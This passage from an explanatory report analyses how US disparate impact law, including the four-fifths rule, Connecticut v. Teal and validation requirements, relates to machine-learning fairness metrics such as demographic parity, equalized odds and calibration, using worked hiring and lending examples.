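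The same paragraph lists exceptions in both directions. A smaller difference can still count as adverse impact if it is significant "in both statistical and practical terms", or if the employer has discouraged one group from applying. A larger difference may not count if it rests on small numbers and is not statistically significant, or if special recruiting has made the pool of minority or female candidates atypical. In later questions and answers on the Guidelines, the agencies said the rule was "not intended as a legal definition".

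Little of this survived in the computer science version. Feldman and colleagues introduced the metric in 2015, in *Certifying and Removing Disparate Impact*. By their definition, a data set "has disparate impact" if

P(selected | minority) ÷ P(selected | majority) ≤ 0.8

The formula leaves out the exceptions and the employer's practice, since it uses only a table of people and decisions. It also treats a reason to investigate as a finding. Watkins and Chen distinguish four things now called "disparate impact": a body of law, a ruling that someone has broken it, the legal analysis behind that ruling, and this ratio. Popular fairness toolkits then spread the ratio among developers who had no reason to know about the other three.

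The denominator also changed. The Guidelines divide each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate, while the metric always divides by the majority's rate. Suppose a model selects 30% of minority applicants and 21% of majority applicants. The metric is 1.43, well above the four-fifths threshold, but the ratio under the Guidelines is 0.70, the same as for the résumé screener. This matters for current language models because several of the audits described above found gaps in favour of Black and female candidates, which a developer relying on the 2015 formula could miss.

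The metric has also spread to fields where the original rule never applied. According to Watkins and Chen, the main federal fair lending regulations do not mention it, so a lender whose model scores 0.85 has met a standard that its regulators did not set. Raghavan and Kim nevertheless report in *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness* that vendors cite the rule as a measure of legal compliance in lending and housing as well as hiring. Some auditors have adopted it too, now that New York City requires audits of hiring software.

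The rule may soon lose its official standing even in employment. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) that the Guidelines are unconstitutional because they push employers towards decisions based on race. According to the National Law Review, the EEOC's agenda then projected a final rule in November 2026 that would rescind the agency's interpretive parts of the Guidelines from January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposal had gone to the White House for review. The agency had apparently not published a final rule by early December. Other agencies could still use the Guidelines after a rescission. The Labor Department has its own copy, *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978), which was still in the Code of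 Federal Regulations in June.

Rescinding the four-fifths clause would probably change court decisions less than one might expect. The EEOC (2026) states that it can make binding rules under Title VII only on procedure, recordkeeping and reporting. Judges were therefore never obliged to follow the clause, and most have treated it as non-binding.

### Could the difference be chance?

Two groups will rarely have identical selection rates, even if the employer treats them identically. Courts therefore ask how likely a difference of the observed size would be if group made no difference to selection. A common calculation divides the gap by the amount of variation that chance would typically produce:

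z = (p_A − p_B) ÷ √[ p(1 − p)(1/n_A + 1/n_B) ]

Here p_A and p_B are the two groups' selection rates, n_A and n_B are their numbers of applicants, and p is the selection rate for all applicants. The résumé screener selects 405 of 1,500 people, so p is 0.27 and the denominator is 0.0243. The gap is 0.09, which makes z about 3.7. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about twice in 10,000 trials.

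A difference is commonly called statistically significant if chance would produce it less than 5% of the time, which corresponds to a z above 1.96. In *Castaneda v. Partida*, a jury selection case, the Supreme Court referred to "two or three standard deviations", a less precise threshold based on the same idea. Courts also use the chi-squared test and Fisher's exact test, which occasionally give different results.

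The four-fifths rule and the significance test can give opposite answers, as these variations on the screener show.

| Selected from A | Selected from B | Ratio | Four-fifths rule | z | Significant at 5%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 of 1,000 | 105 of 500 (original screener) | 0.70 | Fails | 3.70 | Yes |
| 300 of 1,000 | 125 of 500 (tuned to equalized odds) | 0.83 | Passes | 2.03 | Yes |
| 30 of 100 | 10 of 50 | 0.67 | Fails | 1.31 | No |
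| 300 of 1,000 | 140 of 500 | 0.93 | Passes | 0.80 | No |
| 3,000 of 10,000 | 1,400 of 5,000 | 0.93 | Passes | 2.54 | Yes |

Tuning the screener to equalized odds raises it above the four-fifths threshold, so a developer using a toolkit would see a pass. A plaintiff could still show a statistically significant gap, but if the screener picked one more person from group B, z would fall to 1.94 and the gap would no longer be significant. The employer with 150 applicants fails the rule by a wide margin, but chance would produce a gap like that about 19% of the time. Raghavan and Kim give a starker example, in which a firm hires three of ten men and two of ten women. The firm fails the four-fifths rule, and if it had hired one more woman in place of one of the men, it would fail in the other direction.

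The last two rows describe the same model at different scales, and both meet the fairness constraint of two percentage points from the earlier example. The gap is well within the range of chance with 1,500 applicants but statistically significant with 15,000. A vendor whose model screens millions of people can expect almost any remaining gap to be significant, however trivial, so a developer cannot choose a value of ε that will be safe at every scale. Testing on a small sample hides the problem because few gaps are significant in 300 résumés, while the number of real decisions keeps growing after the model is in use.

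Courts have declined to treat the four-fifths ratio as decisive, either for or against a claim. In *Watson v. Fort Worth Bank & Trust* (1988), Justice O'Connor wrote that it had never been more than a rule of thumb for the courts. The Ninth Circuit had already called it "not legally binding" in *Clady v. County of Los Angeles* (1985), and the Third Circuit observed in *Stagi v. National Railroad Passenger Corp.* (2010) that it had not been particularly persuasive as a prerequisite for a claim. A ratio below four-fifths can be enough to satisfy the first step of a claim, as in *M.O.C.H.A. Society v. City of Buffalo* (2012), but it may not be when the sample is small, as in *Fudge v. City of Providence Fire Department* (1985).

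Of these cases, *Isabel v. City of Memphis* is the most similar to tuning a model for a fairness metric. After giving police officers a written promotion test, the city lowered the pass mark from 70 to 66 so that the results would satisfy the four-fifths rule. The Sixth Circuit did not treat that rule as the legal test, and it still upheld a finding of disparate impact based on other statistical tests.

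### Is the difference large enough to matter?

If enough data can make any gap statistically significant, significance is a poor guide to how serious a gap is. Some courts therefore also consider practical significance, meaning whether the gap is big enough to matter. The four-fifths ratio makes more sense here, as one way to describe the gap's size. An employer using the tuned screener would point out that its ratio is 0.83 and that parity would require only 25 more selections from group B.

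Other courts accept a statistically significant difference even if it is small. *Jones v. City of Boston* (2014) concerned the city police department's drug tests on hair samples. Over eight years, about 1.3% of Black officers and cadets tested positive for cocaine, compared with just under 0.3% of white ones. Roughly 99% passed in both groups, so the adverse impact ratio was about 0.99, and a fairness toolkit would probably not flag it. The First Circuit held that the officers had proved the first step of a disparate impact claim because the difference was statistically significant. It declined to require practical significance as well, and wrote of the four-fifths rule that courts "should not treat the rule as generally decisive".

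That ruling looks odd if one compares pass rates, but quite reasonable if one compares failure rates, since Black officers were more than four times as likely to fail. A gap of a given size in selection rates lowers their ratio much more when few people pass than when nearly everyone does. Raghavan and Kim compare an employer that hires 2% of white and 1.5% of Black applicants with one that hires 90% and 73%. The first has a ratio of 0.75 and fails the four-fifths rule over half a percentage point. The second has a ratio of 0.81 and passes, although it rejects 27% of Black applicants and 10% of white ones. They doubt that the first employer is the greater threat to equal opportunity. The rule therefore holds the developer of a highly selective model to a much stricter standard than one whose model rejects few people, for reasons unrelated to discrimination.

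### Who belongs in the comparison?

A selection rate depends on the population used as its denominator, and the parties often dispute which population to use. Watkins and Chen give the example of women hired as firefighters in Brooklyn, who could be compared with the women of Brooklyn, where the firefighters serve, or with the women of the whole city, where the applicants come from. Plaintiffs have lost cases by choosing too broad a population, though courts sometimes accept general population figures.

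In *Wards Cove*, workers at an Alaskan salmon cannery showed that the cannery jobs went mostly to nonwhite workers and the better jobs elsewhere in the company mostly to white ones. The Supreme Court held that this comparison did not by itself establish disparate impact, because the cannery workers were not necessarily candidates for the other jobs. The proper comparison was between the racial makeup of the people in the better jobs and that of the qualified people in the relevant labour market. The majority also worried that if a raw imbalance were enough to make a case, many employers would see quotas as their only practicable protection.

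How a court defines "qualified" can determine whether a model tuned to a fairness metric shows a disparity. Suppose a court counted only the screener's 400 qualified applicants from group A and 150 from group B. The original screener selects 60% of those in group A and 50% of those in group B, which gives a ratio of 0.83 and a z of 2.1. After tuning to equalized odds, both rates are 60% and the disparity disappears. Restricting the pool to qualified applicants turns a test of demographic parity into a test of equal opportunity, so an employer that had tuned for equalized odds would argue hard for the narrower pool. The court should not accept that pool on the basis of the employer's own labels. It is easier to justify limiting the pool to people who hold a licence that the job undeniably requires. But if "qualified" means whatever the challenged model was trained to predict, the employer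 would be assuming at the first step what it has to prove at the second.

Some software has no obvious pool. Raghavan and Kim describe a tool that searches a platform's profiles and recommends the ten best matches to a recruiter. Nobody has applied, so the pool might be everyone on the platform, everyone in the industry or everyone with suitable qualifications. A developer who reports that such a tool achieves parity has chosen one of these pools, and a plaintiff can argue for another.

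### Which practice caused it?

Even when a gap is large, statistically significant and measured in the right pool, the plaintiff must identify the specific practice that caused it. *Wards Cove* imposed this requirement, and Congress kept it in 1991, with the exception for inseparable elements described earlier, when it reversed other parts of the decision.

The Office of Legal Counsel would make this harder by requiring the plaintiff to show, from the first pleading onwards, that the practice itself caused the disparity, rather than "external factors" or the employer's other practices. The screener's maker could then argue that the gap comes mostly from the difference in base rates, 40% against 30%, which existed before anyone applied. Applied strictly, though, that argument would have defeated the plaintiffs in *Griggs*, because Duke Power did not run North Carolina's segregated schools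 or cause the shortage of diplomas among Black workers. The opinion gives the current administration's reading, but judges hearing private plaintiffs' cases must still follow *Griggs*.

### *Connecticut v. Teal*

The Supreme Court held by five votes to four in *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982) that an employer cannot defend how it selects people merely by showing that its final selections are balanced.

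A Connecticut state agency required candidates for permanent supervisor posts to pass a written test. Of 259 white candidates, 206 passed, or 80%. Of 48 Black candidates, 26 passed, or 54%. The ratio of the Black pass rate to the white pass rate was 0.68, and by the formula above z is about 3.8. Four Black employees who had already been working as provisional supervisors failed the test and sued. About a month before trial, the agency promoted 11 Black and 35 white candidates from among those who had passed. That was 23% of the 48 Black candidates and 13.5% of the 259 white candidates, so the final result favoured Black candidates.

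The agency argued that this "bottom line" settled the case in its favor. Justice Brennan, writing for the majority, disagreed because Title VII protects individuals. The statute forbids an employer to limit or classify employees in a way that deprives "any individual" of opportunities because of race. An employee shut out by an unjustified test gains nothing when the employer promotes someone else of the same race. The dissenters replied that disparate impact is a theory about groups, which plaintiffs prove with group statistics, so ignoring the group's final result makes little sense.

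Under the Guidelines' own bottom-line clause, the agencies will not usually examine the parts of a job's selection process, or take action over them, if the process as a whole has no adverse impact. The EEOC and its partners framed this as prosecutorial discretion, so it does not protect an employer against a private lawsuit.

*Teal* poses a problem for developers who tune only the last stage of a hiring system. Suppose a filter first removes applicants with gaps in their employment history, and a model then ranks the rest. The filter removes a larger share of group B, and the developer tunes the model until the final selection rates match.

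| | Group A | Group B | Lower rate ÷ higher rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 500 | |
| Pass the filter | 700 (70%) | 250 (50%) | 0.71 |
| Selected by the model, of those who passed | 210 (30%) | 105 (42%) | 0.71 |
| Selected, of all applicants | 210 (21%) | 105 (21%) | 1.00 |

The final selections satisfy demographic parity exactly. But the 250 people from group B whom the filter removed never reached the model that was supposed to compensate them, and under *Teal* they can challenge the filter on its own. The tuning also created a second disparity, because group A now has the lower selection rate among those who passed the filter. Its members could bring the same kind of claim against the model.

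*Teal* is harder to apply to a single model that processes the whole résumé and gives one output. Such a model may well penalise employment gaps and offset the penalty elsewhere, but a plaintiff can hardly point to a step that excluded her. If a court treats the model as one inseparable practice, its final output is the natural thing to measure, and parity in that output would count for more. Justice Powell suggested in his dissent that employers might fold their tests into one overall decision, leaving plaintiffs only the final result to attack. Replacing a chain of filters with one fine-tuned model has roughly that effect.

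Averaging across jobs can also hide a disparity. Suppose a company uses one model for warehouse and office posts, with 500 applicants from group A and 250 from group B for each. For the warehouse, the model selects 200 from A and 50 from B, or 40% and 20%. For the office, it selects 100 from each group, or 20% and 40%. Across the company it selects 30% of both groups, so a test of demographic parity on the pooled data would find no gap. But for the warehouse alone, the ratio of group B's selection rate to group A's is 0.5, with a z of about 5.5. *Teal* concerned steps rather than jobs, but its reasoning carries over, since an office offer to someone else doesn't help a group B applicant for the warehouse. The four-fifths and bottom-line clauses are also part of a scheme that covers selection for "a job". A developer who wants parity to be useful in court therefore has to check it for each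 post, and probably for each place too. Raghavan and Kim warn that a model with equal selection rates in New York may not have them in Atlanta, and that sometimes no useful model will achieve parity in both.

Two groups can also pass a cutoff at equal rates but rank differently, as in the earlier example of ten applicants. If recruiters work down the list in order of score, a court would look at that use of the ranking, and the pass rate at the cutoff would be of little help.

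### What parity is worth in a lawsuit

Parity still helps an employer legally. If a model selects both groups at the same rate for the job in question, over the relevant period and from the right pool, a plaintiff has no disparity on which to base a claim unless she finds one in a separate step of the selection process. The employer then doesn't have to show that the model is job related, which is expensive to do. Raghavan and Kim see both good and bad in this. Some vendors already test their models, remove the inputs that contribute most to a gap, rebuild, and repeat until the statistics look acceptable, and they may never learn why the gap existed. Raghavan and Kim still want courts to keep comparing selection rates, because doing so doesn't require reliable data on who would have done the job well.

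However, the law does not require parity. Title VII expressly states that it does not require employers to give any group preferential treatment because of a statistical imbalance in their workforce. An employer with a ratio of 0.70 can win by proving that its screener is job related, unless the plaintiff offers a better alternative. Without that proof, an employer can lose even with a ratio of 0.83 if the remaining gap is significant.

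Demographic parity is also not a defense to a claim of disparate treatment. In the earlier example, the 90 people struck off group A's list could bring such a claim.

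## Do equal error rates or calibration correspond to the employer's or lender's defence?

Calibration comes closer to the defence than equal error rates do, but neither can replace it. An employer whose practice has a disparate impact must prove that the practice is related to the job, and a lender has long had to prove something similar about credit risk. Both need evidence that the people their model favors tend to do better afterwards, whereas a fairness metric compares one group with another. For example, a lottery that picks 30% of applicants satisfies equalized odds exactly, because it selects 30% of the qualified and 30% of the unqualified in every group, but it does nothing to identify people who can do the job.

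### What the employer or lender has to prove

Title VII defines neither "job related" nor "business necessity", and courts have disagreed about how strictly to hold employers to them. In *Lanning v. SEPTA* (1999), the Third Circuit considered a test that required would-be transit police in Philadelphia to run 1.5 miles in 12 minutes, which far more women than men failed. The court held that the cutoff had to measure the minimum needed to do the job successfully, and that showing fitter officers were better officers was not enough. The employer won three years later, with more evidence about what the job demanded. Other courts have required less of employers. The Office of Legal Counsel would accept any practice that rationally serves a valid business purpose, though its opinion does not bind courts, as the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell points out.

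An employer also has to justify how it uses a score. *Uniform Employee Selection Guidelines*, the agencies' questions and answers on the 1978 Guidelines, describes a warehouse job in which workers must lift 50 pounds and gain nothing from being able to lift more. The employer may reject applicants who cannot lift 50 pounds, but it should not rank the others by strength. In a typing pool, faster typists produce more, so ranking applicants by speed makes sense. Most screening models produce a ranking, so employers who use them need evidence that higher scorers do better across the whole range being ranked, as well as evidence that people above the cutoff do better than people below it.

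In lending, regulators set the standard. The official commentary on Regulation B, which implements the credit statute, long allowed a practice with a disparate impact only if it met "a legitimate business need" that the lender could not reasonably achieve as well by less disparate means. Its example was a minimum income requirement for an overdraft line of credit. The requirement might exclude more women and minority applicants, but it would probably be permissible if income had a demonstrable relationship to creditworthiness at that level of credit. The federal regulator has now dropped disparate impact from the regulation. Mortgage lenders still face disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, where the Supreme Court lets defendants explain the "valid interest" a policy serves.

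Lenders can usually defend their models more easily than employers can. A default is a recorded event that costs the lender money, so a model that predicts defaults plainly serves the business. Employers have no equally clear record of who turned out to be a good employee.

### Three kinds of validation study

A validation study collects evidence that a selection procedure identifies people who can do the job. The Guidelines, reproduced in the EEOC's part of the Code of Federal Regulations, accept three kinds of validation study.

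A criterion-related study compares scores with a measure of job performance, which psychologists call the criterion. The maker of the résumé screener could score the original résumés of several hundred recent hires and check whether those with higher scores made fewer errors in their first year. The agencies generally want the relationship to be statistically significant at the 5% level. They set no minimum correlation, but they warn that they will look closely at a weak correlation from a large sample if the procedure has a large adverse impact. This is a concern for big vendors because, with 2,000 employees, a correlation of 0.05 would be significant even though the score accounted for only 0.25% of the variation in performance.

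Two of the Guidelines' technical warnings apply directly to machine learning. If developers choose a model's weights to fit one sample, its performance on that sample will overstate its validity, so they should test it on people outside the sample. The model's scores also must not influence the performance ratings used to validate them. If managers can see a new recruit's score when they rate the recruit, a high score may cause the high rating it was meant to predict.

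A content study shows that the procedure is a representative sample of the job, as a typing test is for a typist. A debugging exercise could qualify for a programming job. The agencies do not accept content studies for traits such as intelligence, personality, judgment or leadership, so an employer whose language model infers "leadership potential" from résumés could not defend the model with a content study.

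In a construct study, the employer must show that a procedure measures an underlying characteristic and that this characteristic matters for the job. For example, it might show that a puzzle test measures spatial ability and that warehouse planners depend on that ability. Construct studies seem well suited to models that score traits, but they are demanding. In their questions and answers, the agencies describe them as newer and less developed than the other two kinds of study, and advise employers to find someone with a high level of expertise.

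An employer that buys a model can rely on a study done elsewhere if the jobs involve substantially the same major work behaviors and the study includes evidence about fairness between groups. The Guidelines rule out promotional literature and customers' testimonials as evidence.

The Office of Legal Counsel considers all this far too burdensome. It counts 34 "essential" documentation requirements for a criterion-related study, 19 for a content study and 25 for a construct study. The government's own personnel agency, OPM, has since removed references to the Guidelines from its hiring regulations. Even if other agencies do the same, Title VII will still require employers to demonstrate that a challenged practice is job related, and a sound study will remain the most direct way to demonstrate this.

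### Unfair tests and the origins of calibration

The Guidelines also define an unfair test. According to the Labor Department's copy in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, a test may be unfair when one group characteristically scores lower but does not do correspondingly worse on a measure of job performance. In an example from the agencies' questions and answers, one group averages 40 on a test and another averages 50, but both do the job equally well. Some uses of the test would then be unfair to the first group.

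The questions and answers put the general idea in terms of what a score means. A test may be unfair when the same score implies different expected job performance in different groups. That is very nearly calibration within groups:

E(performance | score s, A) = E(performance | score s, B), for every score s

Here E(performance | score s, A) is the average performance of people in group A with score s. If performance has only two values, qualified and not qualified, this is the calibration formula given earlier.

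The idea comes from research that followed the Civil Rights Act. *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2018) compares that research with modern machine learning. In 1966 the psychologist Robert Guion argued that employers discriminate unfairly when people who are equally likely to succeed in a job are not equally likely to get it. T. Anne Cleary of the Educational Testing Service turned a similar idea into a statistical check for bias. She fitted one line that predicted college grades from SAT scores for all students. If the line consistently predicted grades too low or too high for one group, she considered the SAT biased for that group. She found little evidence of bias at the three colleges she studied. Later, larger studies found that the SAT predicted higher grades for Black students than they went on to earn.

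Robert Thorndike objected that a test could meet Cleary's criterion and still reject too many people from the lower-scoring group. He wanted the number selected, divided by the number who would succeed, to be the same in each group. For the original résumé screener, this ratio is 300 ÷ 400, or 0.75, in group A and 105 ÷ 150, or 0.70, in group B. The screener would have to select seven or eight more people from group B to meet his criterion.

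In 1971 Richard Darlington showed that these ideas conflict. He expressed each one as a rule for how strongly test scores may correlate with group membership. Suppose job performance has a correlation of 0.2 with group membership and 0.5 with test scores.

| Criterion | Rule | Permitted correlation between group and score |
|---|---|---|
| Cleary | 0.2 ÷ 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Thorndike | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Scores unrelated to group among people who perform equally well | 0.2 × 0.5 | 0.1 |
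| Scores unrelated to group | 0 | 0 |

The third criterion resembles equalized odds and the fourth resembles demographic parity. The first three agree only if the test predicts performance perfectly or the groups perform equally well. Hutchinson and Mitchell point out that under Cleary's rule, the worse the test predicts performance, the more its scores may differ by group. If the test's correlation with performance fell from 0.5 to 0.25, the permitted correlation between scores and group would double from 0.4 to 0.8. A weak test can therefore satisfy Cleary's rule while excluding many people from one group, which is a good reason to require proof of validity as well.

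By 1976 psychologists had also defined the error-rate metrics. Nancy Cole proposed equal true positive rates in 1973, and Nancy Petersen and Melvin Novick considered equalized odds in 1976. The agencies still tied unfairness to what scores predict when they defined it in 1978. They called fairness "a developing concept", but according to Hutchinson and Mitchell, research on definitions of fairness had largely stopped after 1976 without agreement on which to use.

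The provision is weaker than a requirement that every model be calibrated, because it generally applies only where a procedure has an adverse impact and the employer has enough staff in each group for a meaningful study. That excludes most small employers. The wording is also unclear when a gap in test scores is partly reflected in job performance. If group B averages ten points lower on the test and performs slightly worse on the job, a given score may still predict the same performance in both groups. The test would then be fair under Cleary's definition but might not be under Thorndike's.

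An employer that finds a test unfair may replace it, or keep it and use the scores differently so that people's chances of selection match their chances of success. In 1978 that could have meant a separate cutoff for each group, but in 1991 Congress banned cutoffs that differ by race or sex.

### Why the metrics conflict

The résumé screener shows why a developer cannot simply satisfy both kinds of metric. After retraining for equalized odds, it selects 60% of qualified applicants and 10% of unqualified ones in each group. The qualified share of those selected also depends on the base rate, p:

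qualified share = p × TPR ÷ [p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR]

Suppose a model has a true positive rate (TPR) of 60% and a false positive rate (FPR) of 10% for both groups. If 40% of group A is qualified, then 0.24 ÷ (0.24 + 0.06), or 80%, of the people selected from it are qualified. If 30% of group B is qualified, the share is 0.18 ÷ (0.18 + 0.07), or 72%. Group B's share is lower, despite the equal error rates, because a smaller proportion of the group is qualified.

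To raise group B's share to 80%, the developer must let at least one error rate differ between the groups.

| | True positive rate | False positive rate | Qualified share of those selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 60% | 10% | 80% |
| Group B, same error rates as A | 60% | 10% | 72% |
| Group B, same share and true positive rate as A | 60% | 6.4% | 80% |
| Group B, same share and false positive rate as A | 93% | 10% | 80% |
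| Group B, same share and selection rate as A | 80% | 8.6% | 80% |

Alexandra Chouldechova's *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017) proved that if base rates differ between groups, a model cannot achieve all three of equal true positive rates, equal false positive rates and an equal share of qualified people among those it selects. The only exceptions are models that never select an unqualified person or never select a qualified one.

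Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a version for scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). They required calibration within groups, the same average score for qualified people in both groups, and the same average score for unqualified people in both groups. The proof is short. Call the two averages y and x. If a score is calibrated, the average score in a group equals its base rate, so the example gives two equations:

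0.4y + 0.6x = 0.4

0.3y + 0.7x = 0.3

Subtracting the second from the first gives y − x = 1. Since scores run from 0 to 1, y must be 1 and x must be 0, so every qualified person scores 1 and every unqualified person scores 0. All three conditions can therefore hold only if the model predicts perfectly or the base rates are equal.

The law does not require an employer or lender to satisfy every fairness metric, which these results show is impossible when base rates differ. An employer can defend a job-related screener whether or not its error rates match. The theorem matters more when a client asks a vendor to certify that a model is "fair" on one metric. When base rates differ, a plaintiff's expert can respond to a certification of equal error rates by showing that positive decisions are correct at different rates in each group, or to a certification of calibration by pointing to unequal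 error rates. The vendor needs to know which legal question the chosen metric helps to answer, and it still needs a validation study.

### Are unequal error rates evidence of discrimination?

No doctrine in American discrimination law requires equalized odds, although Xiang and Raji note that machine-learning researchers often treat a gap in false positive rates as discrimination in itself. Unequal error rates may still be useful evidence.

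In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), law professor Deborah Hellman makes the best-known case that differences in error rates are relevant to fairness. She argues that calibration concerns what a decision-maker should believe about a person with a given score, while fairness usually concerns how people are treated. A decision-maker who sets a cutoff chooses how to balance two kinds of mistake, such as rejecting people who would have repaid a loan and lending to people who will default. If the ratio of false positives to false negatives differs between groups, the decision-maker may be giving one group's interests less weight. Hellman treats this difference as a reason to suspect unfairness but does not claim that it is unfair in itself.

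The main objection is that error rates can differ even when everyone faces the same standard. Sam Corbett-Davies and Sharad Goel develop it in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018). Suppose a model sorts 600 applicants from each of two groups into a high band and a low band. In both groups, 80% of the high band and 20% of the low band are qualified, so the model is calibrated. It puts 200 people from group A and 100 from group B in the high band, and the employer selects everyone in that band.

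| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants | 240 | 180 |
| Qualified and selected | 160 | 80 |
| Unqualified and selected | 40 | 20 |
| True positive rate | 67% | 44% |
| False positive rate | 11% | 5% |

The true positive rates are 22 percentage points apart even though the employer used one cutoff and each score meant the same thing for everyone. To close that gap, the employer could select 200 people at random from group B's low band, about 160 of whom would be unqualified. But it would reject all 400 people from group A with the same score, and they would have a strong disparate treatment claim.

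The philosopher Brian Hedden goes further in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021), arguing that of the statistical criteria he considers, only calibration could be a requirement of fairness. He imagines people who each hold a coin marked with its true chance of landing heads, and an algorithm that predicts each toss from the marking alone. If the people are divided between rooms with different mixes of coins, the algorithm can violate almost every group metric except calibration when the rooms are compared, yet it treats nobody unfairly.

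Hellman's ratio also depends on how one computes it, so a court would need a reason to prefer one calculation. If one counts people, the original screener makes 60 false positives and 160 false negatives in group A, a ratio of 0.38, and 30 and 75 in group B, a ratio of 0.40. Retraining for equalized odds widens the difference, because group B's ratio rises to 35 ÷ 60, or 0.58. If one instead divides the false positive rate by the false negative rate, retraining removes the difference.

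These objections seem decisive against requiring equal error rates, but Hellman makes a weaker claim, and she is helped by the fact that error rates can reveal a problem that calibration misses. Suppose a lazy developer gives all 500 applicants in group B a score of 30%, and 30% of them are qualified. The score is perfectly calibrated for that group, but an employer using a cutoff of 50% would reject everyone in it. The true positive rate for group B would be zero, which would show that the model cannot distinguish its qualified members from the rest. A single validation study of both groups together could miss this if the model worked well for group A.

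An unequal error rate is therefore best treated as a reason to investigate further. If scores predict equally well in both groups and everyone faces the same cutoff, the gap in error rates probably reflects a difference in base rates. If the model sorts members of one group much less accurately, a plaintiff has a good argument that the employer has not shown the model to be job related for that group.

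### When the labels are biased

All these comparisons assume the employer knows who is qualified. Thorndike had already complained that the debate treated the measure of success as "perfectly relevant, reliable and unbiased". Label bias means the recorded outcomes are wrong in a way that disadvantages a group.

Suppose that 200 of group B's 500 applicants could do the job, the same 40% as in group A, but the managers who supplied the labels marked 50 of them as unqualified. The developer sees 150 qualified people and tunes the screener to equalized odds. The screener selects 90 of those 150 and 35 of the 350 labeled unqualified. If it selects the 50 mislabeled people at the same rate as the others labeled unqualified, it selects five of them.

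| | Group A | Group B, by the labels | Group B, in truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants | 400 | 150 | 200 |
| Qualified and selected | 240 | 90 | 95 |
| True positive rate | 60% | 60% | 47.5% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 10% | 10% |

The error rates match exactly when measured against the managers' ratings, but the screener misses more than half of the people in group B who could do the job. A validation study that used the same ratings would not reveal the problem. The bias might even improve the study's results, since the model would have learned to agree with the managers.

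The law addresses bias in the performance measure more directly than the metrics do. The Guidelines require employers to consider such bias, and to take particular care when measured performance differs between groups. In *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody* (1975), a paper mill had validated its hiring tests against supervisors' rankings of current workers. The Supreme Court rejected the study, partly because nobody could know what the supervisors had considered. An employer in the same position today could satisfy equalized odds and still lose at the second step.

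Measures such as output, error rates and length of service would be better labels than a general rating, because they leave less room for a manager's prejudice. The Guidelines allow them if they matter for the job. A manager can still bias these measures by giving some employees worse shifts or harder accounts.

Repayment records are more objective, but a lender has them only for the people it approved. If its loan officers held group B to a stricter standard, the records cover group B's strongest applicants, and the lender can learn little from them about the ordinary applicants it rejected. The lender could show that its model predicts repayment among past borrowers without knowing how well it predicts repayment among current applicants.

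The problem is worst when a developer fine-tunes a model on past decisions, such as who got the loan or the job. If the model reproduces those decisions perfectly, then measured against them, it has a true positive rate of 100% and a false positive rate of zero in every group, and its scores are calibrated. It meets all the error-based metrics at once because perfect prediction is an exception to the impossibility result. But it is as biased as the people who made those decisions, and its accuracy is not evidence that the applicants it prefers will repay the loan or do the job well.

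## Does the law require a search for a less discriminatory model?

Title VII does not expressly require employers to search for a less discriminatory model. At the third step of a disparate impact case, the plaintiff has to demonstrate that a less discriminatory alternative exists, and the employer is liable if it "refuses" to adopt that alternative. When most cases concerned written exams, the alternative was usually a different exam, which someone had to write and validate. Today a developer can train hundreds of alternatives to a small model in an afternoon. Some legal scholars therefore argue that a firm should have to look for a less discriminatory model before it deploys one with a disparate impact.

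### Why an alternative often exists

A prediction problem can have several equally accurate models, so switching models does not always reduce accuracy. *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Black, Koepke and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with ten people. A model that is 90% accurate is wrong about one of them. That person could be any of the ten, so ten different models have the same accuracy.

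Many models can do a task about equally well but disagree about individuals, which computer scientists call model multiplicity. If the models' mistakes fall on different people, their selection rates for each group can differ too. Part of the variation comes from chance, because training usually involves random starting values, a random order of records and a random choice of which records to set aside for testing. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so among equally accurate models it doesn't favor the one with the smallest gap in selection rates between groups.

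Black, Koepke and colleagues conclude that a model with a disparate impact "almost always" has a less discriminatory alternative, but the counting argument doesn't quite establish this. It shows that a better set of decisions exists for the people in the data, whereas a developer needs a model that also makes good decisions about people outside that data.

When base rates differ, closing the gap must reduce accuracy only if the model's accuracy is already above a certain level, which *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, 2024) works out. In the simplest version, a model's score is its true positive rate minus its false positive rate. The résumé screener selects 315 of 550 qualified applicants and 90 of 950 unqualified ones, so its score is 0.573 − 0.095, or 0.48. A perfect screener would score 1 and have a gap of ten percentage points, the difference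 in base rates. Closing that gap with the smallest loss in score would mean also selecting 50 unqualified people from group B, which would lower the score to 0.95. Any screener that scores less than 0.95 therefore has a possible alternative with no gap and at least the same score.

Few real models come near that level, so the objection rarely holds mathematically. But Laufer and colleagues use the true outcomes to construct the rival model, and they acknowledge that perhaps no reasonable model can achieve the same result.

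### How a search works

A basic search has five steps.

1. Train many candidate models, changing the random seed, the training sample, the features or the fairness penalty.
2. Measure each candidate's accuracy and group gap on data that it did not train on.
3. Discard candidates whose accuracy is below a set tolerance.
4. Choose the remaining candidate with the smallest gap.
5. Test that candidate and the current model on fresh data that played no part in the training or the choice.

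Suppose the maker of the résumé screener trains five candidate models and will accept losing up to half a percentage point of accuracy. The figures for these models are invented.

| Model | Accuracy | Gap in selection rates | Within tolerance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current screener | 78.3% | 9.0 points | |
| Candidate 1 | 78.6% | 8.1 points | Yes |
| Candidate 2 | 78.1% | 4.2 points | Yes |
| Candidate 3 | 76.2% | 1.5 points | No |
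| Candidate 4 | 77.9% | 5.1 points | Yes |
| Candidate 5 | 78.4% | 6.0 points | Yes |

The developer chooses candidate 2. Its gap on fresh data will probably be larger than 4.2 points, perhaps six, because the lowest of several measurements is usually low partly by luck. If it is six, and the current screener's gap is still nine points on the same fresh data, the improvement is three points, not 4.8.

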